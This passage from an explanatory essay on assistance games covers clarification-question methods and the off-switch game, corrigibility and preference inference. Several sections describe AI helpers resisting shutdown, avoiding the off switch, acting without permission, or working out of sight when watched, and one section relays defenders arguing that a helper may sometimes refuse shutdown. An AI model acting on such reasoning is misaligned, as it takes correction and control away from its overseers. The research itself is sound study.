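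LookOut could also do part of a task. If a message mentioned "next week" but no particular day, LookOut opened the calendar at that week and left the rest to the user. Horvitz preferred this to a precise guess that the user would have to undo.

Many later systems instead ask questions until the model's confidence passes a single threshold. Someone has to tune that threshold for each task, because 90 percent confidence may be enough for guessing an animal but far too little for a diagnosis. Dong and colleagues tested both as guessing games, with a correct diagnosis scoring ten times as much as a correct animal. With a small penalty per question, their rule scored 14.14 on the two games combined, and the best-tuned threshold scored 11.49. Across these games, flight recommendations and online shopping, the rule matched or beat the best-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. To keep the calculation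 manageable, they limited the assistant to questions with a fixed set of answers.

### Asking first or being corrected later

An assistant can also learn what someone wants by getting it wrong and being told. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, include this in a method called REVOIR, which they published in September. They set the problem up as an assistance game in which the two parties talk. Then they give the assistant a fixed model of how the user answers, so what it computes is a best response to a fixed policy. At each turn it goes through four steps:

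1. **Belief.** A language model reads the conversation and proposes several things the user might mean, five in the main test. It scores each for how well it fits what she has said, and the rescaled scores $w_n$ serve as probabilities.
2. **Value of acting.** The model drafts an answer and rates it from 0 to 1 against each meaning. The weighted average, minus any cost, is $R(b)$. If she can correct the assistant afterwards, it imagines the correction she would make under each meaning, updates its belief to $b_n$ and rates a second attempt:
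$$V^{\text{act}} \approx R(b) + \big(1-\max_n w_n\big)\sum_n w_n\big[R(b_n) - C_{\text{correction}}\big]$$
The factor in front of the sum is a rough estimate of the chance that she will have to correct it.
3. **Value of asking.** The model proposes five questions. For each one it imagines her answer under every meaning, updates its belief, and works out the value of acting from there. Then it subtracts the cost to her of reading the question and writing the answer.
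4. **Decision.** If the best question is worth more than acting, it asks. Otherwise it acts.

One of the ambiguous questions was who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*. Edmund Gwenn did in the 1947 film, and Richard Attenborough did in the 1994 remake. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 70 percent chance she means the older film and a 30 percent chance she means the remake. A right answer scores 1, and having to answer a question or correct the assistant subtracts 0.1 (these numbers are invented too). If the assistant has only one attempt, answering scores 0.7 on average and asking first scores 0.9, so it asks. If she can correct it, answering scores 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97, so it answers. Answering first then scores higher because it loses the 0.1 only when the first answer is wrong, while asking loses it every time. In the closed-road example, acting first would work only if she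 could object before she had walked far down the south road.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions, with one language model playing the user and another grading the final answer from 0 to 1. These are the results when a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, ran the assistant:

| Method | Questions, one attempt only | Score | Questions plus corrections, when she can correct | Score |
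|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |
| Prompt the model to reason, then ask or answer | 3.80 | 0.541 | 5.09 | 0.568 |
| Ask until fairly certain | 3.86 | 0.522 | 11.86 | 0.541 |
| REVOIR, short messages | 1.94 | 0.537 | 2.24 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR, long messages | 5.57 | 0.553 | 3.85 | 0.562 |

The last two rows differ in how many words the user will read and write before a message becomes a burden to her. The methods that ask questions have similar scores, so REVOIR mostly saves her effort. When corrections became possible, the version with long messages needed fewer exchanges in total, while the other methods needed more. The version with short messages asked half as many questions, but the corrections made its total slightly higher than before. The saving also takes computing power, since even the short-message version processed about four times as much text as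 the ordinary prompted model.

In the second test, ADAPT, a simulated household robot cooks for people with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. REVOIR satisfied 58.8 percent of preferences for users whose profiles were among its examples and 56.0 percent for new users. An earlier model trained to ask questions in this task satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. Without example profiles, REVOIR satisfied 51.5 and 49.5 percent for the same two groups. This roughly matched a robot that always asks, with an eleventh of the questions, so REVOIR's lead over that robot came from knowing what other people tend to want.

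Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini, an ordinary reasoning model, at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the "low" setting, it asked very few questions, and its answers improved only a little, and not steadily. They found similar trends in other reasoning models and suggest that the extra reasoning goes into composing a better answer, with little going into considering whether the user meant something else.

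Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did well in a different way, by covering several interpretations in one answer. When asked about Santa, it listed the actors from four versions of the story. With some reasoning switched on, its direct answers scored higher than any of the methods that asked questions, because the grader didn't take marks off for length. A helper can cover every possibility when the help consists of words and the user doesn't mind reading, but not when it has to steer someone down one of two roads.

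REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it will miss a question whose main use is to set up a better one. It also hasn't been tested with real users. Nine people read logged conversations and judged whether the last answer would have satisfied them, and they agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases. But they would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers that the simulated user rejected. Most of those 10 looked fine but conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant, so real users may not notice and correct such mistakes.

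### What people leave out and what models fail to ask

When people do notice a mistake, they may not explain it. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, had 19 people play the operator of a business, such as a delivery company, while a language model drew up the day's plan. The operators had notes with facts that the model lacked, for example that vehicle 1 had to be back by 10:00. After a wrong plan, 43 percent of their replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7 percent for a standard simulated user. A bare "no" is enough if there are only two possibilities, as with the two films, but it is much less useful for a plan with dozens of vehicles and time limits. Methods that rely on later corrections are therefore likely to work less well with people than tests with simulated users suggest.

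The same benchmark measures whether models ask about the right things. A program computes how much each hidden fact matters, as the loss that even the safest plan risks if the planner doesn't know whether the fact holds:

$$\Delta = \min_{x}\,\max\{\text{loss of plan } x \text{ if the fact is false},\ \text{loss of plan } x \text{ if it is true}\}$$

If the same plan is best whatever the answer, Δ is zero and the fact isn't worth asking about. In the same task, vehicle 1's return time changes the best plan, but vehicle 2's 10:40 return deadline doesn't, though it sounds just as important. Tang and colleagues call facts like vehicle 2's deadline twins, and include them to distinguish asking good questions from just asking many.

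The three models that asked regularly uncovered 39 to 52 percent of the useful facts before their first plan, and 32 to 41 percent of the twins. On the larger tasks, they were no better at uncovering useful facts than twins. GPT-6.1 Sol asked about eleven questions per task there and still learned only 37 percent of the useful facts. Although it was the strongest planner of the four models in the study, 58 percent of its first plans were impossible to carry out, compared with 5 to 28 percent when a model had all the facts from the start.

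Telling a model to ask more questions helps up to a point. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) had models turn vague requests into database queries, with a limit on the number of questions set in advance. Most questions concerned real ambiguities when the limit was two, but only about half did when it was ten. The rest were unimportant or impossible for the user to answer. Models also differ in whether they ask too much or too little. In *LHAW* (2026), which removed details from instructions for long tasks, GPT-5.2 asked for needless clarification in 38 percent of the trials in which it asked anything, while Gemini models were the most likely to ask too little.

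### Training a model to ask

The value-of-information methods use a model without further training. Another approach is to train the model, and the simplest thing to teach it is how much asking a question is penalized. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, put a penalty for asking a question and a penalty for each word of the answer into the prompt. The assistant could guess, list several answers, or ask one question first. Its reward was the accuracy of the final answer, on a scale of 0 to 100, minus those penalties. For each request, they generated many conversations and found which of the three actions did best on average across the user's possible meanings. They then trained the assistant on the best conversations in which it took that action, which kept it from imitating lucky guesses.

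| How often the model asked | Questions free | Price 2 | Price 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model (Gemma 2 9B) | 55% | 43% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | 34% | 30% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 24% | 34% | 50% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more often as questions became more expensive. The trained model also adjusted sensibly to prices it hadn't seen in training.

Teaching an assistant what to ask is harder, because somebody has to know which details are missing. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (October 2026), Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues got around this by removing details themselves, from descriptions they already had. They took long, precise descriptions of photographs, split each into separate facts, hid between one and fifteen of them, and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request for a picture. The assistant, a small model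 called Qwen3-8B, could ask as many questions as there were hidden facts. A simulated user who knew the full description answered only what the assistant asked. The assistant then wrote its own description and was rewarded according to the share of hidden facts it included. The training compared 32 conversations about the same picture and reinforced those that recovered more hidden facts than average.

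With a patient simulated user, training raised the assistant's recovery of hidden facts from 27.7 to 78.2 percent. When neither version could ask questions, the trained one recovered about 14 percent and the untrained one about 15 percent, so the assistant had learned to ask rather than just guess better. Training with users who might break off at any moment was meant to teach it to ask the most valuable questions first, but this made no clear difference, even with impatient users.

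Then 76 people tried it. Each saw a picture, wrote a request for a copy, and answered as many questions as they liked, up to fifteen.

| Average per picture | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words exchanged | 195 | 267 |
| Gain in the image's similarity to the original | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

People got closer copies of the target in less time and answered fewer questions, but each question was about 21 words longer and each answer about 17 words longer. The similarity gains are small in absolute terms because a person's first request was often detailed already. Participants could see the target throughout, whereas someone deciding what she wants for dinner has no target to look at.

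The trained assistant still stopped asking questions too early when it could choose when to stop. With simulated users, it recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less than when it had to use all its questions. This is not surprising, because the number of questions was fixed during training, so the assistant had no practice in deciding when to stop. In the human study, the participants decided. *Asking What Matters* (2026) also covers the number of questions, for programming tasks. It trained another small model by rewarding relevant questions that the user could answer, and the model matched GPT-5 with 3.0 questions per task instead of 5.1.

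### A helper that only advises

A designer who doesn't trust the helper's estimate of $p$ can take the third row out of the table altogether, so that the helper may suggest the south road but can't steer anyone onto it. De Peuter and Kaski (2022), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, study assistants of this kind. At each step the assistant recommends an action, the person does what she thinks best, and the assistant learns from her response. Their model of her has two stages. First she picks an action $a$ on her own. Then she compares it with the recommendation $a'$ and switches with probability

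$$P(a \to a') = \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-\beta_2\,[\hat Q(a')-\hat Q(a)]\big)},$$

where $\hat Q$ is how good she believes an action to be and $\beta_2$ is how carefully she compares the two.

Advice limits the damage from a false model. If the woman on the north road wants the post office, the south road is 20 points worse for her, and with $\beta_2 = 1$ she would almost never take it. The protection is weaker if she is careless or trusting. With $\beta_2 = 0.1$ she would follow the bad advice 12 percent of the time, losing about 2.4 points on average.

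She may also turn down good advice, because the formula uses her own beliefs. If she thinks the north road is open, a machine's recommendation to take the other road gives her no reason to switch. De Peuter and Kaski's assistant therefore tries to infer her biases along with her goals. In one of their two simulated tasks, she plans a day trip from a list of 100 attractions, and about half of the simulated planners refused to consider anything more than 500 metres from their current route. An assistant that worked out whether she had this habit did better than one that assumed everybody had it or one that assumed nobody did.

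One experiment compared an assistant that only gave advice with one that could also make changes itself. When the task was planning a day trip, the mixed assistant reached good plans with less of the person's time, partly because it could add a distant attraction that she would have refused to consider. After she had taken 8 actions, it beat every assistant that didn't give advice, while the advice-only assistant needed 18 actions to do so. But she had no way to stop the mixed assistant when it made a bad change.

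In the second task, a simulated manager ran a small business's stock of three products for 50 rounds, where mistakes cost money immediately and she couldn't undo them. Over the whole run, she earned an average of 185.5 with pure advice and 175.0 with the mixed version, compared with 123.7 without help. A machine that knew her true objective and made every decision earned 187.6. The mixed version beat pure advice only when she had time for fewer decisions, from about 19 to just under 50. Letting the assistant act therefore saved her effort in both tasks, but in the second it lowered the final result as well as her control.

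All of these people were simulated, and the assistant's model included the kinds of bias they had. De Peuter and Kaski also warn that an assistant with enough knowledge of someone's biases to give advice she will accept could use that knowledge to weaken her control over what happens.

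## Whether uncertainty about her goals makes a helper accept being stopped

If a helper misjudges what a person wants, she can limit the damage by stopping it, provided it lets her. But it may have a reason to resist. In Russell's example, a machine rewarded for fetching coffee can't fetch it once it is switched off, so keeping people away from the switch helps it finish. The same is true of almost any task.

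Uncertainty about what she wants might remove this reason, because the machine can then treat her reaching for the switch as evidence that it is doing something wrong. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) modeled this idea in *The Off-Switch Game* as a game small enough to solve exactly.

### The off-switch game

The helper is considering one action and moves first. It can switch itself off, act at once (disabling the switch if necessary), or announce the action and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Let $U$ be the value of the action to her, with being off worth 0. She knows $U$, while the helper has only a belief about it.

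If she is rational, she allows the action when $U$ is at least 0 and switches the helper off otherwise. The three choices are then worth

$$\text{act: } \mathbb{E}[U], \qquad \text{switch off: } 0, \qquad \text{wait: } \mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)].$$

Whatever $U$ turns out to be, $\max(U,0)$ is at least as large as $U$ and at least as large as 0. Its average therefore can't be lower than either of the other two values:

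$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \;\ge\; \max\big(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\big).$$

So waiting is never worse than acting or switching off. It is strictly better if the helper thinks $U$ could be either positive or negative, because waiting prevents the harm that acting would cause when $U$ is negative and keeps the benefit that switching off would lose when $U$ is positive.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) works through an example of Russell's in which a program might book someone an expensive hotel. The program assumes the booking is equally likely to be worth any amount to her from −40 to 60. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the program asks first, she agrees 60 percent of the time, and those bookings are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, the program still asks, but asking is worth only slightly more than booking at once, 40.5 compared with 40.

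The proof requires her decision to depend on $U$. Suppose the helper expects her to switch it off a fixed share of the time, whatever the action is worth. Waiting then yields only a fraction of $\mathbb{E}[U]$, so it is never better than both acting immediately and switching itself off. She doesn't have to be teaching the helper anything, because the proof holds her policy fixed. A helper with a fixed-policy model therefore has the same reason to wait as a partner in a full assistance game, as long as its model links her use of the switch to what she wants.

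The helper also has to be uncertain about $U$. If it is sure, waiting has no benefit when she is rational and leads to a worse result when she isn't. But a helper made as uncertain as possible would have no idea which action to propose. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the helper was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more likely to wait but less useful, and the loss grew with the number of actions it had to choose from.

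### When she might give the wrong answer

Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability $p$ and −20 otherwise, like steering the woman with the heavy bag onto the south road. She gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whichever answer is right. Then

$$\text{act: } 30p-20, \qquad \text{switch off: } 0, \qquad \text{wait: } 10p(1-\varepsilon)-20(1-p)\,\varepsilon.$$

Waiting beats switching off when ε is below $p/(2-p)$, and it beats acting when ε is below $2(1-p)/(2-p)$. The smaller of these limits decides.

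| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | The helper waits if ε is below | Otherwise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 0.43 | switches itself off |
| 0.9 | 7 | 0.18 | acts without waiting |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 0.02 | acts without waiting |

The more confident the helper is, the more reliable she has to be for it to wait for her. At $p = 0.99$ it won't wait if she gets one answer in twenty wrong, because waiting is worth about 9.4 and acting is worth 9.7. Acting leaves her slightly better off if the helper's confidence is justified, but if that confidence comes from a false model of her, the helper acts before she can correct it.

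Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a gentler kind of error, in which she is Boltzmann-rational and errs mostly when little is at stake. If the helper's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(\text{she overrules it}),$$

where $\pi(U)$ is the probability that she allows an action worth $U$, and $\pi'$ is the slope of that curve. The second term is what the helper would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. The first is the value of her knowledge, which grows with the helper's uncertainty and with how closely her answers track $U$. Their example of a negative Δ is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do, the toddler doesn't, and it would be irresponsible to give the toddler a big red off switch. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues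 (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, later solved the game for any belief and any pattern of human error, and found that the helper's choice depends on just five statistics.

Neth uses the flat error rate. In the hotel example with a range of −10 to 90, the program stops asking once the chance of a wrong answer exceeds about 1.2 percent. That is a low threshold, since the program might mishear her, and she might lie or deceive herself about what she wants.

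Neth also distinguishes deferring from learning. A helper that could hear her answer and then decide for itself would never lose by listening, but a helper that defers is bound by her answer. Suppose the helper that is 99 percent sure has a principal who is wrong 5 percent of the time. If she says stop, Bayes' rule lowers its confidence only to 84 percent. Going ahead is still worth about 5.2 on average, so the helper goes ahead if it is free to decide.

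This weakens the original case for the game, which was that designers wouldn't have to write down her reward function correctly because the helper would always defer to her. If she can make mistakes, whether the helper defers depends on its starting belief about her rewards, and Neth sees no reason to think that this belief is easier to write down correctly than the reward function.

A helper that gives extra weight to the worst case might prefer not to get the information, because it could be misled. A helper that isn't sure it will update its beliefs correctly might also prefer not to get it. No real machine can be sure of that, because exact updating is computationally intractable.

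### When to obey an order

An order to stop is one of many orders a person might give a robot. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that gets an order at every step and chooses whether to follow it. The person knows θ, which describes her goals, but the robot learns about θ only from her orders. The robot's *obedience* is the probability that it follows an order, and its *autonomy advantage* is how much more reward it earns on average than a robot that always obeys.

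If the robot's model of her is correct, this advantage is never negative. The best robot treats every order as evidence about θ, computes the average θ given all the orders so far, and takes the action that is best for that average. If she is perfectly rational, her latest order is the best action for every θ that fits her past orders, so the robot always obeys. If she makes mistakes, it sometimes disobeys. As it learns θ, it comes to follow only the correct orders. The more mistakes she makes, the more she can gain from this in the long run, but the robot takes longer to learn θ because her orders are poorer evidence.

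A simpler robot ignores how likely each θ was before she gave any orders and picks the θ that makes her orders most likely. It follows her first order as long as some θ would make that order the best choice. It also doesn't need to know how error-prone she is, because a mistake in her rationality parameter scales every reward by the same factor and doesn't change which action is best.

A robot that is uncertain about her goals still has to know what she might care about. If it rates recipes by taste and speed alone, an order to leave out the nuts looks like a mistake because the robot doesn't consider allergies. Milli and colleagues simulated this with ten actions and ten relevant features. A robot that lacked some of the features disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot with extra, irrelevant features was more obedient than it needed to be but still did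 better than one that always obeyed.

"Should Robots Be Obedient?" also describes a way for the robot to detect that its model is missing features the person cares about. The robot obeys for a trial period, ten orders in the paper's test, and checks how many of those orders it would have followed under its model if each had been the first. If its list of features is complete, it should have followed nearly all of them. If the number is clearly lower, the robot goes on obeying. In the simulations this helped when features were missing and did no harm when they weren't. The paper recommends aiming for robots that judge orders intelligently, but erring on the side of obedience until the models are better.

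### An error that no order can reach

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game in which a programming error makes her orders useless. A safe action is worth 1 to her. A risky one is worth $2-52\theta$, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its value is either 2 or −50. One robot in ten has a plus sign instead of the minus and computes $2+52\theta$.

The faulty robot values the risky action at 2 or 54, either of which is better than 1. It is still uncertain about θ, but nothing she can tell it about θ will change its choice. The error and the bad value of θ occur together 5 percent of the time, which gives her an average loss of 2.5. The rest of the game can't make up for this, since it never gives her more than 2. Adding an off switch partway through the risky action doesn't help, because the faulty robot values stopping at 0 and carrying on at 2 or 54.

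Carey then tries to repair the robot. If the designers hard-code it to stop on command, she can order the safe action and switch off any robot that disobeys, which gives her 0.9 on average. But the faulty robot will avoid the place where the switch works if there is a route around it. A large reward for shutting down makes even a sound robot shut down at once without helping her. The designers could instead reward the robot for shutting down with exactly what it would have earned by carrying on. This works if avoiding the switch slightly lowers the robot's reward, but fails if it slightly raises it, for instance because the robot can use the switch's parts for something else.

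The trial period that Milli and colleagues suggest can also miss an error. Suppose the robot's model treats shutting down and some other action as the same action. The robot predicts her orders perfectly during the trial, but afterwards it performs the other action every time she tells it to shut down.

Carey doesn't dispute the proof about the off-switch game, but he objects that a shutdown button is meant for cases where everything else has failed, so it shouldn't depend on the reward function, the starting belief and the list of actions all being right. He would prefer a small shutdown module whose code people can verify, in a system that has no incentive to remove it. He thinks such a system can feasibly be described within the assistance-game framework, but his paper doesn't provide one.

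### When each knows something the other doesn't

In the original game, she knows everything the helper knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. In the paper's example, an assistant has written code to delete some of her files. The code is either legacy or modern, and her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, with all four combinations equally likely. The assistant can see only the type of code, and she can see only the version.

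| Value of running the code | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she learns nothing about the code from being asked. She expects an average of −1 on version 1.0 and refuses, and she expects +2 on version 2.0 and agrees, so the pair earns 1 on average. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Being asked now lets her infer that the code is modern, so she agrees only on version 2.0, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 1.75.

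Although the person is perfectly rational and has the same goal as the assistant, under the best pair of policies the assistant acts without permission half the time and sometimes runs code she would have vetoed.

In this case, the assistant could solve the problem by saying one word, "legacy" or "modern", before she decides. It could then ask every time, and the pair would earn 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the assistant can tell her everything it has observed, there is a best pair of policies in which it always defers. But if it can tell her only part of what it has observed, giving it more messages to choose from can make it defer less often.

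Giving her more information can also make the best assistant ask her less often. In a variant where the version is 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, the best assistant always asks when she sees only the first digit. When she sees the full number, it stops asking about one of the two types of code, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33. The extra information lets them run the code in a better set of cases, but only if the assistant decides some of those cases without asking.

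If the person knows nothing that the helper doesn't, the helper never waits for her in at least one of the best pairs of policies. This case is uncomfortable because people worry most about being able to shut down systems that know far more than they do.

Garber and colleagues argue that these policies can be objectionable even though they earn her the highest possible reward, because the reward in the model may not capture everything she cares about. A helper that avoids shutdown to maximise a simplified version of her goals may do something she would have wanted to prevent.

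### Fully updated deference

The off-switch game ends after one decision, but a helper that works for longer loses more by being off, because it can't learn or act in later rounds. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if such a helper has other sources of information, it might disable the switch, learn what she wants from them, and then decide whether to act.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, have made this into a general objection. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* imagines an AI that gives each of three theories of what people value a probability of one third. It starts to pursue the first and sees its programmers walking towards the off switch. It concludes that the first theory is wrong, which leaves the other two with a probability of one half each.

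Suppose, with invented numbers, that a compromise between the two remaining theories would achieve 50 percent of what is possible under the true theory. If the AI shuts down, people will pursue the true theory themselves and achieve 60 percent, so shutting down is better than compromising. But if the AI avoids the shutdown and watches people until it knows which theory is true, it can then achieve 95 percent, which is better still. The AI therefore has enough reason to resist shutdown before it has learned anything, because it expects to learn later.

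If one of the three theories is right, people do well, getting 95 percent instead of 60. But if all three are wrong, the AI still settles on the one that best fits the evidence, and then no longer has any reason to let people correct it.

Convincing the AI that it can't learn any more by watching people would not keep it deferring to them. It defers because it believes that their behaviour follows what they value, and if that is true, it can learn by watching them. If no evidence could ever settle what they value, the AI gains nothing from their decisions and pursues the average of its theories as if that were a fixed goal.

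Russell and Yudkowsky argued about this in replies published in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Russell thinks the objection misunderstands the proposal. He argues that an AI could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given every better goal a probability of zero, which they should never do. Even if they left out the exactly correct goal, the AI might find one within 0.1 percent of it. People would then get at least 99.9 percent of the possible value, probably far more than they would achieve alone.

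Yudkowsky answers that the AI doesn't have to be certain. It will stop learning when it expects no more useful evidence, and it can predict when that will happen. He also thinks that every learning rule anyone knows how to state would end up far from what people value. A perfect rule would produce an AI that does the right thing, but even that AI wouldn't let anyone edit the rule.

The post correctly concludes that they disagree about whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of people that nothing can correct. But they also agree on a lot, and neither claims that uncertainty would make the AI stop if its starting belief ruled out the truth. Vendrov's *Updated Deference Is Not a Strong Argument Against the Utility Uncertainty Approach to Alignment* disputes the three-theory example but accepts that the approach may have other difficulties that nobody can resolve. Paul Christiano's comment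 on that essay explains that the objection matters to many researchers because they expect the starting belief to be wrong and had hoped corrigibility would mean they didn't have to get it right.

Some defenders of assistance games accept that a helper may sometimes refuse to shut down, and think it should, just as parents who care about a toddler would not act on its angry wish that they were dead. A helper with a correct model of the person it helps would refuse only when stopping was bad for her by her own standards. It would also have good reason to spend a long time learning those standards before doing anything drastic. These defenders concede that the safety margin may be thin. If the helper's model of how her behaviour reflects her values is slightly wrong, it could learn a slightly wrong reward function, and she could not rely on being able to switch it off.

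### A stop that isn't in the plan

A helper that takes her plan as given may still have reason to resist being stopped, because the plan probably doesn't include stopping halfway. Suppose a kitchen robot gets a reward of 1 if the pancakes get made and 0 if they don't, and she tells it to stop after the eggs go in. The robot is already certain of her goal, so her order can't change its belief about what she wants. By the robot's objective, the order is a mistake, and a helper that is certain of its objective does best by preventing mistakes.

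Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a babysitting robot programmed to take the children to the park on Saturdays. One Saturday the park is on fire. The mother barricades the door and screams at the robot not to go, but it keeps trying to take them because it is Saturday. A helper that infers her goals would take the barricade as strong evidence that she wants the children at home.

Most real planners can't resist being stopped, even if their objective gives them a reason to. The search-and-rescue robot can fetch a medkit and hand it over, but none of its actions can affect an off switch. The responsive planner that stacks lettered blocks goes back to inferring her goal whenever she departs from their joint plan, so a stop would interrupt it. It would then look for a goal that explains what she did, and would find the right one only if its list of possible goals included wanting nothing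 more done.

Designers can add a rule that the robot halts on command, whatever the plan requires. That is probably enough for a kitchen robot, but Carey's problem returns with a more capable planner. Suppose the planner maximises its chance of completing the plan, and has learned that the person stops it one time in ten when she can see it working and never when it works in the next room. It will then work in the next room.

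"Deference" can therefore mean several things. When the cook says stop, a robot that defers to her plan finishes the pancakes. A robot that defers to her inferred goals works out why she said it, and may carry on if it decides she misspoke and still wants pancakes. If it defers to the cook herself, it stops, even if it is sure she will regret it.

### Building deference in directly

Some researchers want to make deference the machine's objective, so that it doesn't depend on what the machine believes about her goals. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose training AI models whose one overriding aim is to keep a designated person able to understand, correct and control them. Such a model has no reason to stop deferring when it learns more about what she values, because it doesn't defer in order to get that information.

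Potham and Harms give examples that show how strict this standard is. If she tells the model to throw away all the food in the pantry, it should do so. A model that gives the unexpired cans to a food bank fails, because it is pursuing something other than her control. A model also fails if it refuses her request for a pamphlet denying the Holocaust and sends her accurate history instead. To prevent misuse, Potham and Harms rely on certifying the people in charge, audits, legal liability, and technical limits on some actions that apply whatever the person orders. These technical limits fit poorly with making her control the model's single target.

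They also suggest that corrigibility might reinforce itself, since a model that wants to be correctable would help people make it more correctable. They haven't tested this, as their paper is a research plan that proposes experiments on models with 7 billion to over 70 billion parameters. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which THE Journal reported on in September 2026, has a simpler rule of the same kind, requiring models to accept shutdown.

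In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) uses several objectives and ranks them. In order, they are waiting for her approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. Each has a weight large enough that the lower ones together can't outweigh it. For example, if task rewards range from −20 to 20, weights of 83, 43, 42, 41 and 1 satisfy his conditions in the simplest case. Waiting then scores +83 and acting without permission scores −83, a difference of 166. The other objectives together can favour acting by at most 165.

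The helper that was 99 percent sure of its action would now wait, even for someone who gives the wrong answer 5 percent of the time. She loses about 0.3 per decision as a result if the helper's confidence is justified. Nayebi proves that the ranking makes the helper wait whatever each of them can see, so the odd effects of information in the file-deletion game disappear.

But Nayebi proves that corrigibility and net benefit are logically independent, so a helper can have either without the other. For example, if the action is worth +10 with probability $p = 0.6$ and −20 otherwise, and she approves everything, a perfectly obedient helper leaves her 2 points worse off on average. If $p$ is 0.99, a helper that never asks leaves her 9.7 points better off on average.

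To get both, Nayebi adds two conditions. The person must be vigilant, meaning she switches the helper off whenever she expects its action to be worse than stopping, and having the helper off must not itself be harmful on average. Under these conditions, his ranked helper never leaves her worse off on average. This relieves the helper of judging when her orders are mistaken by requiring her to judge every proposal it makes.

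The helper could have to make a lot of proposals. In the one-step game, it asks permission every time, and answering takes her no time or effort. A kitchen robot that asked before lifting each spoon would be safe but impractical. Developers would also have to train a model to estimate each of the five objectives. Nayebi shows that small errors in those estimates, or in the helper's planning, cause only a proportionally small risk of failure. But the guarantee no longer applies if an attacker rewrites the helper, and he proves that no general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary rewritten helper will ever misbehave.

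## What happens when the helper's model of her is wrong

Suppose the cook adds a second spoonful of salt to her soup. The obvious explanation is that she likes salty soup, but another fits just as well.

| How she chooses | What salt is worth to her | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| She picks the best option | +1 | Adds salt |
| She picks the worst option | −1 | Adds salt |

Watching her for longer doesn't help, because both explanations predict salt every time. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) generalise this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They define a *planner*, $p$, as the rule that converts a reward function $R$ into a policy, so the planner contains all of her rationality and biases. The helper can observe only the resulting policy, $p(R)$. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function,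 because a planner can ignore the reward and always output the same policy. Her behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward function.

Ng and Russell showed that many rewards can make the same policy optimal. If the person always acts optimally, a helper can narrow down these rewards by watching her in other environments, but this doesn't work if she may be irrational in ways the helper doesn't know.

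Occam's razor doesn't let the helper rule out a cook who reliably picks the worst option for herself, even though that explanation seems far-fetched. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner $p$ and the reward $R$. By this measure, $(-p,-R)$ is about as simple as $(p,R)$, because it only adds two minus signs. Other absurd explanations are simpler than the sensible one, such as that she wants nothing at all and just happens to act this way. A program for that needs little more than a description of her policy, which any correct explanation must also reproduce.

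The sensible explanation is longer, because it has to record which of her actions are mistakes and how large they are. In one experiment, irrelevant digits changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible planner has to include details like that. Armstrong and Mindermann offer the claim that the sensible explanation is longer as a conjecture, since a formal definition of "sensible" would already solve most of the problem. The result also depends on the programming language, because someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character.

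They conclude that a helper needs *normative assumptions* about which rewards are likely or what counts as a mistake, and that it can't get these from observation. People must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when somebody else is being irrational. The Boltzmann formula also makes one by requiring β to be zero or more, which excludes the cook who is most likely to choose her worst option. The result doesn't prevent a helper from learning what she wants, but what it learns depends on an assumption that her behaviour can't confirm.

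### How accurate the assumption has to be

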